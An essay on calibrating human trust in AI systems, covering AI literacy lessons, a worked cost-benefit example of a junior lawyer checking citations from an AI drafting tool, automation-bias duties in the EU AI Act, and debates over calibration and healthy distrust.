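Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that schools should teach calibrated trust as a goal in its own right. In one of their lessons, students sort cards showing animals, draw their sorting rules as a decision tree, and then write the rules as code. They start with a ready-made game, change it, and then design their own. Afterwards, students should be able to see a misclassified animal as the result of particular rules or data rather than as proof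 that the machine is useless. Few lessons go this far; in a review they cite, 69 of 89 activities on one common type of machine learning only let students use a model.

Haritz and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method improves calibration. They cite earlier studies to argue that AI literacy recalibrates trust instead of just raising it. In one, by Chiang and Yin, people who had learned about machine learning relied on models that performed well and were more cautious when results were uncertain or flawed. This supports the argument directly, because it compares reliance on good and bad models. In another, general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI, while AI literacy lowered it. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system too much, so this study is weaker evidence of recalibration.

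Brief teaching may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson helped students regulate their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 study in which a short intervention did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

### A tool that drafts legal citations

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) mentions a cost-benefit account of over-reliance, in which people weigh the benefit of an AI's suggestion against the mental effort of the task. Suppose Amara, a junior lawyer, uses an AI tool that adds citations to her arguments. About 2% are wrong, because the case doesn't exist or doesn't support her point. A wrong citation that reaches the court does £1,000 of harm on average, including harm to her client. Checking a citation takes £30 worth of her time, because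 she has to find the judgment and search it for the relevant passage. Since the expected harm from an unchecked citation is only £20 (0.02 × £1,000), checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

The developers then copy the cited passage directly from a database of judgments and display it beside Amara's sentence, which cuts the cost of a check to £6. Checking every citation is now worthwhile, although the tool is no more accurate and her opinion of it is the same. Under Loi and colleagues' formula, this improvement lowers her trust because she now plans some monitoring. A company that tried to maximize trust in this sense would reject this change.

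Next, the developers add an automatic search that flags any citation it can't match to a judgment. Suppose that out of 1,000 citations, it flags 15 of the 20 wrong ones and 30 of the 980 right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Chance of being wrong | Expected harm if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 15 | 33% | £333 |
| **Not flagged** | 950 | 5 | 0.5% | £5 |

The flag makes Amara's beliefs about individual citations more accurate. She now has a strong reason to check the flagged ones, but checking the others, at £6 each, costs slightly more than it saves. If she checks only the flagged ones, the checks and the remaining errors together cost £5,270, compared with £6,000 for checking everything, but five false citations reach the court. A firm that can't accept those errors should still have her check every citation.

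The wording of the flag matters too. If it reads "No matching judgment found", she knows what the search did, whereas with "low confidence" she has to guess. Unflagged citations should not carry a label such as "verified", because the search can't establish that a real case supports her point.

If the developers had instead added a paragraph to each citation explaining why the case is relevant, this would not have helped Amara spot wrong citations if the model wrote equally convincing paragraphs for right and wrong ones. It would only have made her more willing to rely on the tool. A quotation generated by the model has the same problem, because it looks like the passage from the database but may be as false as the citation.

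Before showing her the passage, the tool could also ask her to write down what the case needs to establish. If it did this for every citation in a long document, she would probably start typing the first thing that came to mind. If it asked only about flagged citations, it would interrupt her for 45 in every 1,000. Most of those would be good, but enough would be bad to keep her attention.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

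European law turns some of these aims into duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. Amara's tool would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helped a judge research the law would. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

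Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes from the experiment with 400 people that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior". A judge may know about automation bias and still accept a false citation when tired. Article 14's duties to let overseers interpret and override the output are more promising, because they give providers a reason to show the source passage as well as a warning. But the article sets no test of whether overseers reject a system's mistakes. Regulators could use a measure like Schemmer and colleagues' self-reliance ratio for this.

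### Objections to calibrated trust as a goal

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration is too narrow a goal for many decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the path in heavy fog as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. The recommendation was accurate, but nothing in the exchange prompted her to consider waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced.

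Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, even if their probabilities are not. In a *large-world* problem, people can't list all the outcomes and may still be working out what they want. To measure whether people's trust is calibrated, researchers need a correct answer and a stable goal to compare it with, and large-world problems often have neither. The AI may even change what the user wants, and therefore the standard she uses to judge its advice.

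Defenders of calibration can reply that the hiker trusted the AI for the wrong goal. Its accuracy about distances was a good reason to rely on it to find the shorter path, but not to get home safely in a storm. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacked functional specificity. If her trust had been well calibrated for each goal, she would have known that the recommended path wasn't necessarily the safer one.

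Researchers who base the study of reliance on decision theory, including Guo, Hullman and colleagues, offer another reply. They compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information and known payoffs. According to Benk and Sokol, Hullman and colleagues argue that studies without such a standard can describe what people do but can't rigorously establish what they should have done. This is a serious challenge to the critics, who also need a standard to say that the hiker decided badly. Benk and Sokol would judge her decision process by asking whether she considered her goals and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that most people would find it absurd to call her choice a success after the injury, however sound the process.

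The replies are convincing for the parts of a problem that have an answer someone can check, such as whether a judgment exists. Whether Amara's client should settle the case has no such answer, and knowing exactly how reliable the citation tool is wouldn't help her decide. She might gain more from a tool that raised options she had overlooked.

In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) accept appropriate reliance as the goal but think that researchers neglect distrust, which they treat as a separate dimension rather than the absence of trust. A person can both trust and distrust a system strongly if she expects it to be useful and stays alert to the harm it could do. What they call "healthy distrust" would help her find reasons to reject particular answers, whereas lower trust would just make her rely on the system less.

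In a widely used trust questionnaire, five of the 12 statements concern distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores for these five and add them to the rest, but a later analysis found that trust and distrust were related yet separate factors. Some of this separation may come from the wording, since people can respond differently to negative statements regardless of how much they trust the system.

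Amara fits the two-dimensional view well if she uses her tool for every case and carefully checks each flagged citation. Her distrust is healthy because the flagged citations are more likely to be wrong. If she were equally suspicious of every citation, she would check more without knowing any better where to look. Distrust therefore has to match a system's failings, just as trust has to match its abilities. Peters and Visser consider their proposal consistent with the aim of appropriate trust.
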